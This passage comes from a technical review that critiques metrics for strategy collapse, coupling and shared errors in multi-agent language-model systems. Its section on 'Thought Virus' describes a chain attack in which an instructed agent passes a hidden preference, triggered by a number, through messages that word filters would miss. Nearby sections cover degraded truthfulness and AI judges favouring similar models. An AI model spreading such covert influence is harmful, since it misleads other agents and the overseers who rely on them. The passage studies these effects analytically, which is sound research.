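Liu calls concentration merited if the favoured strategy is the best one for the tasks, and accepts that the PCI can't distinguish this from concentration that reflects an arbitrary preference of the evaluator. For example, an instruction to ground an answer in an image is of little use to a model that has no image, so an evaluator that marked down answers written with the visual strategies may have been right.

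The same shift in strategy weights, with a PCI of 1.464, can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose an agent answers 90% of questions correctly with "step by step" and 80% with each of the other ten strategies. It would score 80.9% if it used all 11 equally, and 84.8% if it gave "step by step" the published top weight of 0.484. If "step by step" yields only 70% correct answers, the same shift lowers the score from 79.1% to 75.2%.

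Liu uses a correctness baseline to try to measure how much of the collapse is merited. On text tasks with a known answer, a program replaces the evaluator. The drawn strategy wins if its answer is right and the baseline answer is wrong, and the weights stay the same if both are right or both are wrong. The visual tasks have no known answers, so they are decided by coin flips. The resulting PCI was 0.251, and Liu argues that any higher PCI reflects some bias.

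The coin-flip baseline contradicts that argument, because a coin has no preference for any strategy yet produces a PCI of 0.716. A value above 0.251 can therefore come from chance alone.

The text tasks were also probably too easy to show which strategies were better. In the later audit, accuracy on simple tasks was 93%. If two answers are each right 93% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly one is right in only 13% of comparisons (2 × 0.93 × 0.07), or about one of the eight text rounds. With so few updates, the PCI stays low however much the strategies differ on harder problems. The coin flips on visual tasks should have moved the weights more. Under the additive rule, eight of them alone would typically give a PCI of about 0.5, well above the reported 0.251. The audit lists the same figure as a "mixed reference", which is more accurate.

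Liu then tested whether concentration correlates with accuracy across the ten runs in which DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers. The correlation between PCI and accuracy was −0.038. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with ten runs the 95% interval extends from about −0.65 to 0.61. The accuracies were also close together, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

The audit's other measure is expected calibration error, which groups strategies by how often the evaluator preferred them and averages the gap between each group's win rate and its accuracy. From a result of 0.31, Liu concludes that the evaluator's preferences are substantially miscalibrated. But win rate and accuracy are different quantities, and a fair evaluator can have a large gap between them. If every strategy is right 93% of the time and no strategy is better than another, each should win half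 of its comparisons. The gap is then 0.43, which is larger than the 0.31 that Liu treats as evidence of miscalibration.

Both tests cover only self-evaluation. The matching run with GPT-4o returned zero for both PCI and accuracy, and Liu excluded it as a data error, so the evaluator that produced the 1.464 has no accuracy check. The audit's list of limitations also includes a calibration test on held-out tasks that has yet to be done.

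*Contagion Networks* includes a small test of whether shifts in strategy weights harm an agent's work. Three agents each wrote solutions to ten programming problems before and after evaluators had influenced their weights. Correct solutions rose from 5 of 30 to 9 of 30. These numbers are too small to show an improvement, but they give no sign of harm. The paper cautions that a high PCI need not mean worse performance, and suggests that consistency may help in fields such as medical diagnosis but would hurt creative work.

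Evaluators often appear to favour their own answers, and a quality baseline can greatly change the measured size of this related bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusted for evaluator quality by using other models of matched capability. On a set of maths problems, this reduced the measured self-preference by almost 99% on average, which suggests that most of it was uncertainty about which answer was better. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for themselves. A similar adjustment to the PCI could remove most of the apparent bias or leave much of it, and nobody has yet made one for GPT-4o.

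### Entropy and the effective number of strategies

The PCI depends on the number of strategies, even those that the agent never uses. Adding nine unused strategies to the published weights would raise the PCI from 1.46 to 2.17 without changing the agent's behavior.

The effective number of strategies avoids this. It is the number of equally used strategies that would be just as concentrated:

N = 1 / Σwᵢ² = n / (1 + PCI²).

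For the published weights, N is 3.5, and adding the nine unused strategies does not change it. A PCI of 0.716, the coin-flip average, corresponds to 7.3 of the 11 strategies. A reader can interpret "3.5 strategies out of 11" without knowing the range of the index.

A second version of the effective number is e^H, where H is the entropy of the weights. The published weights have an entropy of 1.70, out of a maximum of 2.40, which gives 5.5 effective strategies. This is higher than the first version's 3.5 because entropy gives more weight to rarely used strategies. Both versions count two strategies as different even if they differ only in name and produce nearly the same answers.

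*Contagion Networks* prefers the PCI to entropy because the PCI doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. This is no advantage here, since the weights always sum to 1 before either measure is calculated. The choice of measure does affect how large a change looks. When weights are nearly equal, the fall in entropy is approximately PCI²/2. In one of that paper's experiments, agents with five strategies started from equal weights. Their PCI rose by 0.203, while their entropy fell by about 0.02 from a maximum of 1.61. The same change, from 5 effective strategies to about 4.8, looks like a noticeable collapse when measured by the PCI and almost none when measured by entropy.

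### Baselines and the update rule

A PCI should be compared with a random baseline from the same loop, with the same number of rounds and the same starting weights. The report should give the spread between runs as well as the average. Liu gives the coin-flip value as 0.716 ± 0.012, where the ±0.012 is probably the uncertainty of the average over 200 simulations. A reader who mistook this for the spread between runs would consider almost any other value significant. A second simulation, in which the evaluator favours the first answer, would show how much concentration a position bias can cause.

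The correctness baseline should use tasks that have program-checkable answers and on which the strategies succeed at different rates. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an evaluator should grade signals recorded in external systems, not the agent's own account. For a shop's refund agent, such a signal could be the payment record. The baseline shows how concentrated the weights would become if the agent learned only from results. Comparing the accuracy of the two sets of weights shows whether the evaluator's influence helped or hurt.

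The exact update rule matters as much as either baseline. If one strategy wins 16 straight comparisons, the PCI is 0.57 under the multiplicative rule and 2.24 under the additive one. According to *EPC*, earlier work chose the step sizes so that the PCI would reach roughly 0.5 to 1.5 within 30 rounds, so a value in that range partly reflects the settings. A report should state the rule, the step sizes, the minimum weight and the method of drawing strategies, and preferably include the code.

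## Coupling between tasks and between agents

When one agent's strategy weights narrow, another agent's may narrow too, or the same agent may carry its new habit into a different kind of task. Researchers call these effects coupling, a term that covers three things that need different measurements.

Suppose a developer runs two copies of one model, and the copies never communicate. Each copy has its own strategy weights and performs both text and visual tasks, and the same evaluator judges both copies.

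If coupling means that one agent changes another, these copies are not coupled. A tester could rewrite all of the first copy's weights without changing how the second behaves.

Two copies of an agent with no connection between them may still be strongly coupled, if coupling means that their behavior changes together. The evaluator rewards the same strategies in both, and a vendor's update to the underlying model changes both on the same day. Isolating the copies from each other can't reduce this coupling, because it comes from the evaluator and model they share.

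If coupling means that training on one type of task changes behaviour on another, it can occur within each copy separately. Practice on text tasks may lead the first copy to use "synthesis" on visual tasks too, even without a second copy. Interference and forgetting, defined above, measure such effects as changes in scores, while the coupling coefficient, γ, measures them as changes in strategy weights.

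### Four phases and one coefficient

Liu measures coupling between text and visual tasks by running the loop of act, judge and update in four phases:

1. Start from equal weights and train on text tasks. Call the resulting weights w(T).
2. Start from equal weights and train on visual tasks, which gives w(V).
3. Start from w(T) and train on visual tasks, which gives w(T→V).
4. Start from w(V) and train on text tasks, which gives w(V→T).

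The coefficient for text to visual compares phase 3 with phase 2:

γ(T→V) = ‖w(T→V) − w(V)‖ / ‖w(V)‖.

Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of w. If γ is 0, the earlier text training had no effect. The visual-to-text coefficient compares phase 4 with phase 1 in the same way. The coupling matrix Γ has a row and a column for each task type, with a γ for each ordered pair of different types and ones on the diagonal.

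Suppose there are three strategies. An agent trained only on visual tasks ends with weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and an agent that had text training first ends with (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The differences are −0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the distance is √0.08, or 0.283. The visual-only weights are the reference, and their length is √0.46, or 0.678. Therefore γ = 0.283 / 0.678 = 0.42. The JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.023.

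For a fixed number of strategies n, γ has an upper limit of √n, which is 3.3 for Liu's 11 strategies, although Liu describes it as having no limit. Liu also writes that γ exceeds 1 when the crossed weights are more concentrated than the reference, but it can exceed 1 when the two are equally concentrated. For example, γ between weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is 1.25. A value above 1 usually means that the two agents favour different strategies. Liu recommends bounded measures such as the JSD for comparing conditions.

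### What the crossed runs are compared with

These are Liu's averages for five evaluators. DeepSeek-chat wrote the answers in every case.

| Evaluator | Runs | γ, text to visual | γ, visual to text | JSD | Runs with γ of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, with real images | 10 | 1.145 | 0.937 | 0.342 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.176 | 1.089 | 0.316 | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 8 | 1.059 | 1.008 | 0.230 | 0% |
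| DashScope gui-plus | 10 | 0.273 | 0.341 | – | 70% |
| DeepSeek-chat (itself) | 30 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 97% |

Liu gives the JSD under a separate evaluator as about 0.19 to 0.34. In one early run, visual training appeared to affect text tasks more than text training affected visual tasks, but the difference didn't replicate.

Some of this divergence arises without crossing. When Liu trained agents on text tasks and then more text tasks, the JSD was 0.049. For visual tasks followed by more visual tasks, it was 0.119, between a third and two-thirds of the crossed values. The published totals imply only three runs for these controls.

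When Liu removed "step by step" from the list of strategies, the JSD was still 0.208 in one direction and 0.219 in the other. So the baseline's competition with itself doesn't explain the result, but other alternative explanations remain.

In the first GPT-4o run, text training alone favoured "synthesis" and visual training alone favoured "step by step". When the agents switched task types, the one trained first on text used "synthesis" on visual tasks, and the other used "step by step" on text tasks. Liu calls this strategy inversion, though it can be described more simply as each agent keeping the strategy it already favoured. Because a win in this loop makes further wins more likely, an early favourite tends to persist whatever the tasks are, even if it won by luck.

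If luck decides the favourite, two separate runs will disagree even on identical tasks. For two unrelated sets of weights with the same PCI, γ is roughly

√(2 PCI² / (1 + PCI²)).

This gives 0.82 for a PCI of 0.716, Liu's average for 16 rounds of coin flips, and 1.17 for GPT-4o's PCI of 1.464. The published values for GPT-4o range from 0.83 to 1.18, about as large as the gap between two unrelated runs.

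The same-task controls would answer this objection if they compared separate runs, but not if they compared an agent with its own earlier weights, because the two share a history and would resemble each other anyway. A better control trains two agents separately on visual tasks, gives one a second round of visual training, and then compares the two. Coupling between tasks is then any effect in the crossed runs beyond what this control shows.

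The exact zeros are also surprising, because strategies are drawn at random and two runs should almost never end with identical weights. Liu interprets the 97% for DeepSeek-chat judging itself as near-complete immunity and recommends self-evaluation for that reason. Two runs could match if both gave nearly all the weight to one strategy, which is Liu's explanation for DashScope, where training lasted 50 rounds per phase instead of 30. In that case, a γ of 0 indicates total collapse. This explanation is unlikely for self-evaluation, for which the same paper reports a PCI of only 0.461. A fault that left the weights unchanged would also produce exact zeros.

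### Three agents that judge one another

*Contagion Networks*, also by Liu, applies γ to agents but changes the reference point. Agent j judges agent i's answers for 20 rounds, and

γ(j→i) = ‖w(i, after) − w(i, before)‖ / ‖w(i, before)‖.

The task version compares an agent with where it would have ended without the earlier training, while the agent version compares it with where it began and so also counts changes that j didn't cause. Suppose an agent's weights move from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) while j judges it, which gives a γ of 0.24. If the agent would have reached the same weights under any other judge, γ is the same even though j's preferences had no effect.

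Because of this change, the two sets of numbers aren't comparable, but *Contagion Networks* still describes its coefficients as three to five times weaker than those for GPT-4o and DeepSeek in the cross-task work.

The main experiment uses three copies of DeepSeek-chat, each with five strategies. When they act as judges, one is told to prefer structured answers, one is told to prefer evidence, and one has neutral instructions. In the abstract, γ ranges from 0.157 to 0.352, but the averages over repeated runs range from 0.143 to 0.304. The largest average is for the evidence judge's effect on the neutral agent.

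*Contagion Networks* reports two baselines in which coin flips replace the judge, and both produce γ values similar in size to those from real judges. In one, the average γ was 0.134 for coin flips and 0.202 for the DeepSeek judges (p = 0.180). In the other, it was 0.169 for coin flips and 0.149 for a mixed group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (p = 0.589). Neither difference is statistically significant. A rough calculation from the printed update rule also gives about 0.15 for 20 coin flips, so the method should produce values of this size from random drift alone. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate individual coefficients from noise.

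*Contagion Networks* tested a chain in which the first agent judged the second, the second judged the third, and the third judged the first. The three coefficients were 0.254, 0.113 and 0.191, and their product was 0.0055. The average product over four runs was 0.0126. The paper interprets the product as the share of the original preference that survives, and concludes that chains suppress contagion. But three steps of coin-flip judging, each with a coefficient of 0.169, would give a product of 0.0048 with no preference to pass on.

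Multiplying the coefficients also doesn't measure transmission, because each one measures how far an agent moved, not whether it moved towards the first agent's preference. It isn't clear how a preference would pass from one agent to another, because in the published phases an agent's strategy weights determine how it answers, while its judging instructions stay the same. The paper mentions a shared evaluation memory, but the phases don't include one. The direct test is to let the second agent judge the third both with and without prior exposure to the first. If the paper's average of 0.211 is used for the unexposed case, exposure roughly halved the movement (0.113 / 0.211 = 0.54), but with only one run, this could be due to chance.

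In the fully connected network, each agent's answers went to both of the others for judgement. In this run, described above, entropy fell by about 0.02 and the PCI rose by 0.203, which the paper calls a cascade. But the weights started equal, so entropy could only fall, and 20 rounds of coin flips would raise the PCI by about 0.15, with a spread between runs of about 0.05. In the committee experiment below, one judge acting alone lowered entropy by 0.032, more than the fully connected network did.

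The average γ was 0.247 when GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude all had neutral judging instructions, compared with 0.151 when they had different roles. The paper concludes that the models' built-in tendencies matter more than their instructions and that assigning roles protects a system. However, the neutral condition ran only once, and the paper recommends repeating it. The paper also reports the contribution of the prompts as −63.5%, which comes from dividing the difference by the lower value, 0.151. Relative to the neutral condition, roles reduced γ by 39%.

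**Committees.** Replacing one judge with a majority vote of three reduced γ by an average of 68.9% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. In the original run, γ fell from 0.264 to 0.073. The paper attributes the fall to averaging, because the three judges' weights were nearly identical, and says that averaging reduces γ in proportion to 1/√k for k judges. With three judges, that would be a reduction of only 42%. A majority vote also isn't an average, since the winner's weight rises by the full 8% however close the vote was. Voting can even strengthen a preference. If three independent judges each favour a strategy 60% of the time, the majority favours it 65% of the time. The committee's 0.073 is about half of what coin flips would give, so the fall may be real, but the paper's explanation is probably wrong.

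### A threshold that any mutual influence crosses

*Contagion Networks* proposes a single warning number for a whole group, the spectral radius ρ of the matrix Γ. If each agent's weights have drifted slightly from their usual values, multiplying the drifts by Γ gives the drifts one step later. With repeated multiplication, the drifts eventually grow or shrink by the same factor at each step, and that factor is ρ. A disturbance therefore grows if ρ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The paper predicts a cascade in a fully connected group when ρ is greater than 1.

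With ones on the diagonal, the coupling matrix has a spectral radius of at least 1, however weak the coupling is. For example, suppose three agents each start with a drift of 1 and every γ is 0.2. At each step, an agent keeps its own drift and adds 0.2 times the drift of each of the other two, so its drift grows to 1.4 and then 1.96. The spectral radius is 1.4. If the diagonal entries are zero instead, the drift falls to 0.4 and then 0.16, and the spectral radius is 0.4.

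With the diagonal in place, no agent loses its own drift, so any mutual influence makes the total drift grow. Two agents that affect each other with a γ of 0.001 have a spectral radius ρ of 1.001. The paper advises developers to confirm that ρ is comfortably below 1 before deployment, but no system can meet this condition.

| Judges | Average γ | ρ with the diagonal | ρ without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
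| Three DeepSeek agents | 0.202 | 1.391 | 0.391 |
| Three different models, with roles | 0.149 | 1.296 | 0.296 |
| Three different models, neutral | 0.247 | 1.498 | 0.498 |
| Coin flips | 0.169 | 1.19 | 0.19 |

The paper calls its criterion "nearly tautological" for fully connected networks and recommends removing the diagonal in future work. It says this would not change how it classifies the systems. But with a threshold of 1, every system in the table would move from cascade to suppression.

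The paper relies on the coin-flip row. It concedes that single coefficients are indistinguishable from noise but argues that the whole matrix can be distinguished from it, because ρ is 1.19 for coin flips and about 1.3 to 1.4 for real judges. For three agents with similar coefficients, ρ is close to 1 plus twice the average γ. This rule reproduces the first three rows to within 0.02, but for coin flips it gives 1.34, which is higher than the value for three different models with roles. The coefficients would have to be very uneven to produce the reported 1.19.

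The settings affect ρ even more. Changing only the step sizes of the update rule raised it from 1.067 to 2.344 for the DeepSeek agents.

A meaningful threshold would require measuring the diagonal, which is the share of its own drift that an agent retains from one step to the next without influence from the others. If every γ in the three-agent example is a rate of transmission, the spectral radius is that share plus 0.4. Disturbances then grow if agents retain more than 60% of their drift and die out below that level.

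The other entries would also have to measure transmission. A tester would shift one agent's preference by a known amount and record how much of the shift appears in the next agent, in the same direction and over the same length of time, after subtracting any change that occurs without the shift. Because γ is a distance, it is never negative, so influences that would cancel out in practice add up in the matrix. The tester would also have to check the prediction by running systems on both sides of the threshold. Even if the prediction held, it would apply only to small drifts, since no strategy's weight can exceed 1.

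### A ratio with an explicit baseline

Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, returned to the claim that the spectral radius predicts coupling and marked it as unverified, citing the coin-flip result. The replacement is a ratio called the coupling amplification factor (CAF). It starts from the JSD between each agent's distribution of answers and a uniform distribution, averages this over agents and time steps, and divides:

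CAF = average JSD in the tested condition / average JSD in the baseline.

The baseline is a group of isolated agents working on text tasks. A value above 1 counts as amplified coupling, and a value below 1 counts as convergence.

Naming a baseline is an improvement, but the CAF can miss one agent becoming more like another because it uses each agent's distance from uniform. If two isolated agents have distributions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has a JSD of 0.102 from uniform. If both end at (0.9, 0.1) after communicating, those distances are unchanged and the CAF is 1, although one agent has completely adopted the other's habit. Liu also defines a pairwise version that uses the JSD between agents, which would fall from 0.368 to 0 here. For the same text conditions, the paper reports conflicting pairwise ratios of 0.94 to 1.02 in one table and 0.67 to 0.76 in another.

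The most useful part of the work is an ablation, in which a tester removes one component and repeats the experiment with everything else the same. It showed that an apparent increase in coupling with images came from one piece of the simulator's code. Liu simulated groups of three or five agents over 10 or 20 steps, and the average CAF was 0.84 for text and 1.40 for images. The only code that treated images differently added noise and a shift to the agents' distributions. With that code switched off, the average for images fell to 0.87, and the text results didn't change. With the code on and communication off, CAF was between 1.48 and 1.55, so the effect didn't require contact between agents.

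Liu then tested real models and found values near 1 for text (0.998 and 1.025 for DeepSeek-chat, 1.017 for GPT-4o-mini) and 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini with generated pictures. Liu treats the 1.72 as support for the simulation. But the pictures could have made each agent's answers less evenly spread even without communication. The baseline had neither pictures nor communication, so the experiment also needs a group of isolated agents that see the same pictures.

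Communication in these tests was also unusual. At every third step, a program mixed 30% of the group's average distribution into each agent's own, which automatically reduced the differences between agents by 30%. When Liu gave the agents five different personas, the CAF was 0.88, which Liu interprets as diverse agents converging. But averaging different distributions makes them flatter, so some fall in the CAF was certain whatever the models answered.

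### Information shared between agents

Mutual information measures how much knowing one agent's output reduces uncertainty about another's. Liu compared it with the CAF in the simulation and counted mutual information as a failure because its ratio stayed between 0.95 and 1.00 for both text and images. But the ablation had already shown that the difference between text and images came from the added noise and shift, not from contact, so a good measure of coupling should not have been affected by that difference.

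Mutual information has a different weakness. It is high for the two copies that never communicate if the same evaluator pushes both towards the same answers at the same time. Transfer entropy tries to correct for this by using the order of events. For agents X and Y, it is

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ),

where H(A | B) is the entropy that remains in A once B is known. It measures how much X's present behaviour helps to predict Y's next step beyond what Y's own present behaviour already reveals. If X chooses between two strategies by coin flip and Y copies the choice one step later, the transfer entropy from X to Y is ln 2, or 0.693. In the other direction it is 0.

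Transfer entropy can still be wrong about the separate copies. If a new evaluator reaches the first copy on Monday and the second on Tuesday, the first copy's behaviour will predict the second's, even though neither influences the other. Transfer entropy also requires a lot of data. With five strategies, there are 125 combinations of Yₜ₊₁, Yₜ and Xₜ, too many to observe in 20 rounds.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, examines how agents' information combines. Partial information decomposition separates what several agents reveal about an outcome into redundant information, which each agent reveals on its own, unique information, which only one agent reveals, and synergistic information, which appears only when the agents are considered jointly. For example, if two agents each choose red or blue by flipping a fair coin, and the outcome is whether their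 choices match, the information is entirely synergistic, because neither choice alone helps predict the outcome but both together determine it. These agents had no contact, so synergy alone isn't evidence of coordination.

Riedl compared ordinary groups with groups whose agents had distinct personas, and with groups whose agents had both personas and instructions to think about the other agents. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the ordinary groups had strong synergy over time but little alignment. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Groups did better when the agents aimed at the same goal and contributed different things to it. A single coefficient such as γ can't represent both properties, and a low-coupling target could even discourage the alignment that a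 group needs.

### Changing one agent and measuring another

The most direct way to find out whether one agent affects another is to change the first and measure the second. Testers run two trials from the same snapshots with the same tasks, and change the first agent in only one of them. For the two copies that never communicate, the measured effect will be zero apart from chance, however similar their behaviour is.

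Suppose one shop assistant writes notes that another reads. The second assistant offers a refund in 12% of 400 conversations when the notes are ordinary, and in 18% of another 400 when the notes are altered to favour refunds. The effect is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points. Unlike γ, this result has a direction, a unit that the shop cares about and a margin of error.

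Researchers can also make a change inside the model. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that spread through open messages from one agent to others, and tests the hypothesis that some spread well because models associate their themes with spreading. The experimenters gave an agent based on Gemma or Qwen a particular belief, then strengthened or weakened an internal direction linked to those themes and counted how often the agent tried to contact another. The results tentatively supported the hypothesis, but they show only a change in the sender's willingness to make contact, which is one step in influencing a recipient.

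*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, ICML 2026) followed an influence through six agents. It builds on the finding that an apparently unrelated number in a prompt can shift a model's preferences. For example, including the number 613 makes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more likely to answer "lion" when asked for its favourite animal.

The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and chose the ten that most favoured the target animal. They instructed the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and to spread that love. The other five had only standard instructions, and each agent wrote to the next. After 20 conversations per number, the researchers gave each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked for its favourite animal 200 times. They discarded conversations that mentioned the animal by name, which made up less than 1% of the total.

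They repeated everything with ten random numbers, the control that γ lacks. Conversations about random numbers also made "lion" more common, so a comparison with agents that had no conversation would have overstated the effect of the chosen numbers. The chosen numbers still had a significantly larger effect than the random ones at every position in the chain. On average, they raised the rate of "lion" to 427 times the base rate in the first agent, and this effect weakened at every step, to 3.1 times in the last.

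These multiples make the effect at the end of the chain sound larger than it is. The strongest number raised the rate at which the first agent named the lion to 1,386 times the base rate. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the base rate must be below 0.073%. The last agent's rate was 3.1 times the base rate, so it named the lion in fewer than 1 in 400 answers.

A small effect on a harmless preference can matter as a demonstration, because a filter for the word "lion" would find nothing to block. Weckbecker and colleagues also tested whether chosen numbers could make agents less truthful on 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and in the abstract of *Thought Virus* they say only that this "may degrade" other agents' truthfulness. They expect the link between a number and a behaviour to be specific to each model, so a chain of different models might stop the hidden preference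 from spreading even if every agent passes the number on.

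## Shared errors and the results of a group

Agents that do not influence one another can still fail on the same tasks. In the comparison of System A and System B, this overlap determined whether a majority vote improved on a single agent. If three agents each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, their majority vote is correct on 97.2% of the questions when their errors are independent (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), but on only 90% when all three fail on the same questions.

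The group can also do worse than its members. Suppose three agents take a test of 100 questions. Agents 1 and 2 both fail on five questions, agents 1 and 3 on five others, and agents 2 and 3 on another five. Each agent fails on ten questions and scores 90%, but the majority is wrong on fifteen, so the group scores 85%. If no two agents failed on the same question, the group would score 100%. Three agents that each score 90% can therefore form a group that scores anywhere from 85% to 100%.

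### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Error correlation measures how far two agents' failures coincide. If the agents fail on shares e₁ and e₂ of the questions, and both fail on a share b, the correlation is

φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

The correlation between two agents' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions. Two agents that each fail on 10% of questions, and fail together on 5%, have a correlation of (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.44.

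Correlations between pairs don't determine the group's score. Every pair in the 85% group above has a correlation of 0.44. Pairs also have a correlation of 0.44 in a group where all three agents fail together on five questions and each fails alone on five more, but that group scores 95%. To predict the result of a vote, a tester has to keep each agent's results for every question and count the questions on which most agents fail.

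Error consistency, an older measure, starts from the share of questions on which two agents are both right or both wrong. Two accurate agents agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracies a₁ and a₂ would produce by chance:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂),
k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two agents that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 90% instead, then k = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. When two agents have equal accuracy, k and φ are equal.

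On multiple-choice questions, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CAPA that corrects this. CAPA has the same form as k, but c_obs is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. CAPA also divides chance agreement on wrong answers by the number of wrong options.

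For the same two agents, with four options per question and full confidence in every answer, CAPA is 0.46 if they always choose the same wrong option when both fail, and 0.20 if they always choose different wrong options. The difference matters in a vote because two agents with the same wrong answer outvote a third that is right, while two with different wrong answers leave a three-way tie that someone can notice.

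### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

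Even unrelated models would agree more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two such models each picked the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, they would agree on 54% of their shared failures. But tempting options can't explain why some pairs agree more than others on the same questions. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. Both effects are small next to the 30-point gap between average agreement and chance, so using models from different companies would remove only part of the agreement.

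Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of this trend. If a key marks the wrong option as correct, all models that choose the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent mistakes.

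Shared mistakes also distort grading when models judge other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

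All these figures describe models from mid-2025 or earlier. In a somewhat later experiment, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 mixed groups on a web-research benchmark to see whether mixing models improves a group. Mixed groups with a central coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed groups without a coordinator scored 2.0 points higher. Diversity usually means replacing a strong agent with a weaker one, and the loss in accuracy can be large. Even with independent errors, System A's three agents at 80% reached only 89.6% by majority vote, slightly less than a single agent at 90%.

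### Measuring how a group works

Process measures describe how a group reached its answer. Most treat the group as a graph, with agents as points and messages as arrows between them.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GEMMAS*, propose two. The Information Diversity Score is the average dissimilarity between the outputs of connected agents:

IDS = Σ wᵢⱼ(1 − sᵢⱼ) / Σ wᵢⱼ.

Here sᵢⱼ measures how similar two agents' texts are in wording and meaning, and wᵢⱼ is larger when the agents exchange messages directly and one's output depends on the other's. For three pairs of agents with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and weights of 2, 1 and 1, the score is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.35.

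The second measure, the Unnecessary Path Ratio, is the share of message paths on which fewer than half of the agents gave the correct answer. Suppose three agents form a chain and only the first is right. Of the three paths (first to second, second to third, and the whole chain), only the first to second has at least half of its agents correct, so the ratio is 2/3.

Lee and colleagues had four agents with different roles discuss maths problems for two rounds, after which a fifth agent wrote the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they report systems that differed by only 2.1% in accuracy but by 12.8% in information diversity and 80% in unnecessary paths.

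Those gaps are weaker evidence of hidden waste than they appear. The path ratio depends on whether the agents were right, not on whether their messages added anything. If all three agents in the chain are right, the ratio is 0, even if the second and third only copied the first. The diversity score rises with any difference, even an unhelpful one. One of the four agents in these experiments was told to propose plausible but wrong solutions, which could raise the score without helping to solve the problem.

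For open-ended work, *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a measure that people can check more easily, the Vendi Score, which is the effective number of distinct ideas. The score resembles the effective number of strategies above but also accounts for how similar the ideas are. Two unrelated ideas count as 2, two identical ones as 1, and two with a similarity of 0.8 as about 1.4. When five experts compared pairs of idea sets, the score agreed with them on which was more diverse 87% of the time.

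*ForestBench* (2026) instead compares a group's graph with reference graphs of successful collaborations. The similarity score gives 40% of the weight to the agents' roles, 40% to the links between them and 20% to the graph's overall shape. Using several references makes it less likely, though still possible, that a group scores lower for using a good method nobody anticipated.

### Error amplification

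Error amplification is a group's failure rate divided by the failure rate of one agent working alone:

A = (1 − group success) / (1 − single-agent success).

A value above 1 means that the group fails more often.

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared five designs on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, testing 260 combinations in all. In the independent design, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. Centralised groups have a coordinator that assigns and checks the work, decentralised groups debate, and hybrid groups have a coordinator and also debate. The error amplification figures below come from the published success rates.

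| Design | Success | Turns per task | Error amplification | Published "trace-level" figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The paper's best-known result is that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups only 4.4 times. Kim, Gu and colleagues derived these figures from the tokens in the agents' records, as estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The figures can't be ratios of failure rates, because one agent already fails on 53.4% of tasks and no group can fail on more than 100%. In the paper's regression, the amplification figure derived from these records had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658). The paper also reports that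 the same independent groups made only 4.6% more factual errors than one agent.

The independent design doesn't test majority voting either. Its program never compares the agents' answers, so it can't benefit when the agents are wrong on different questions.

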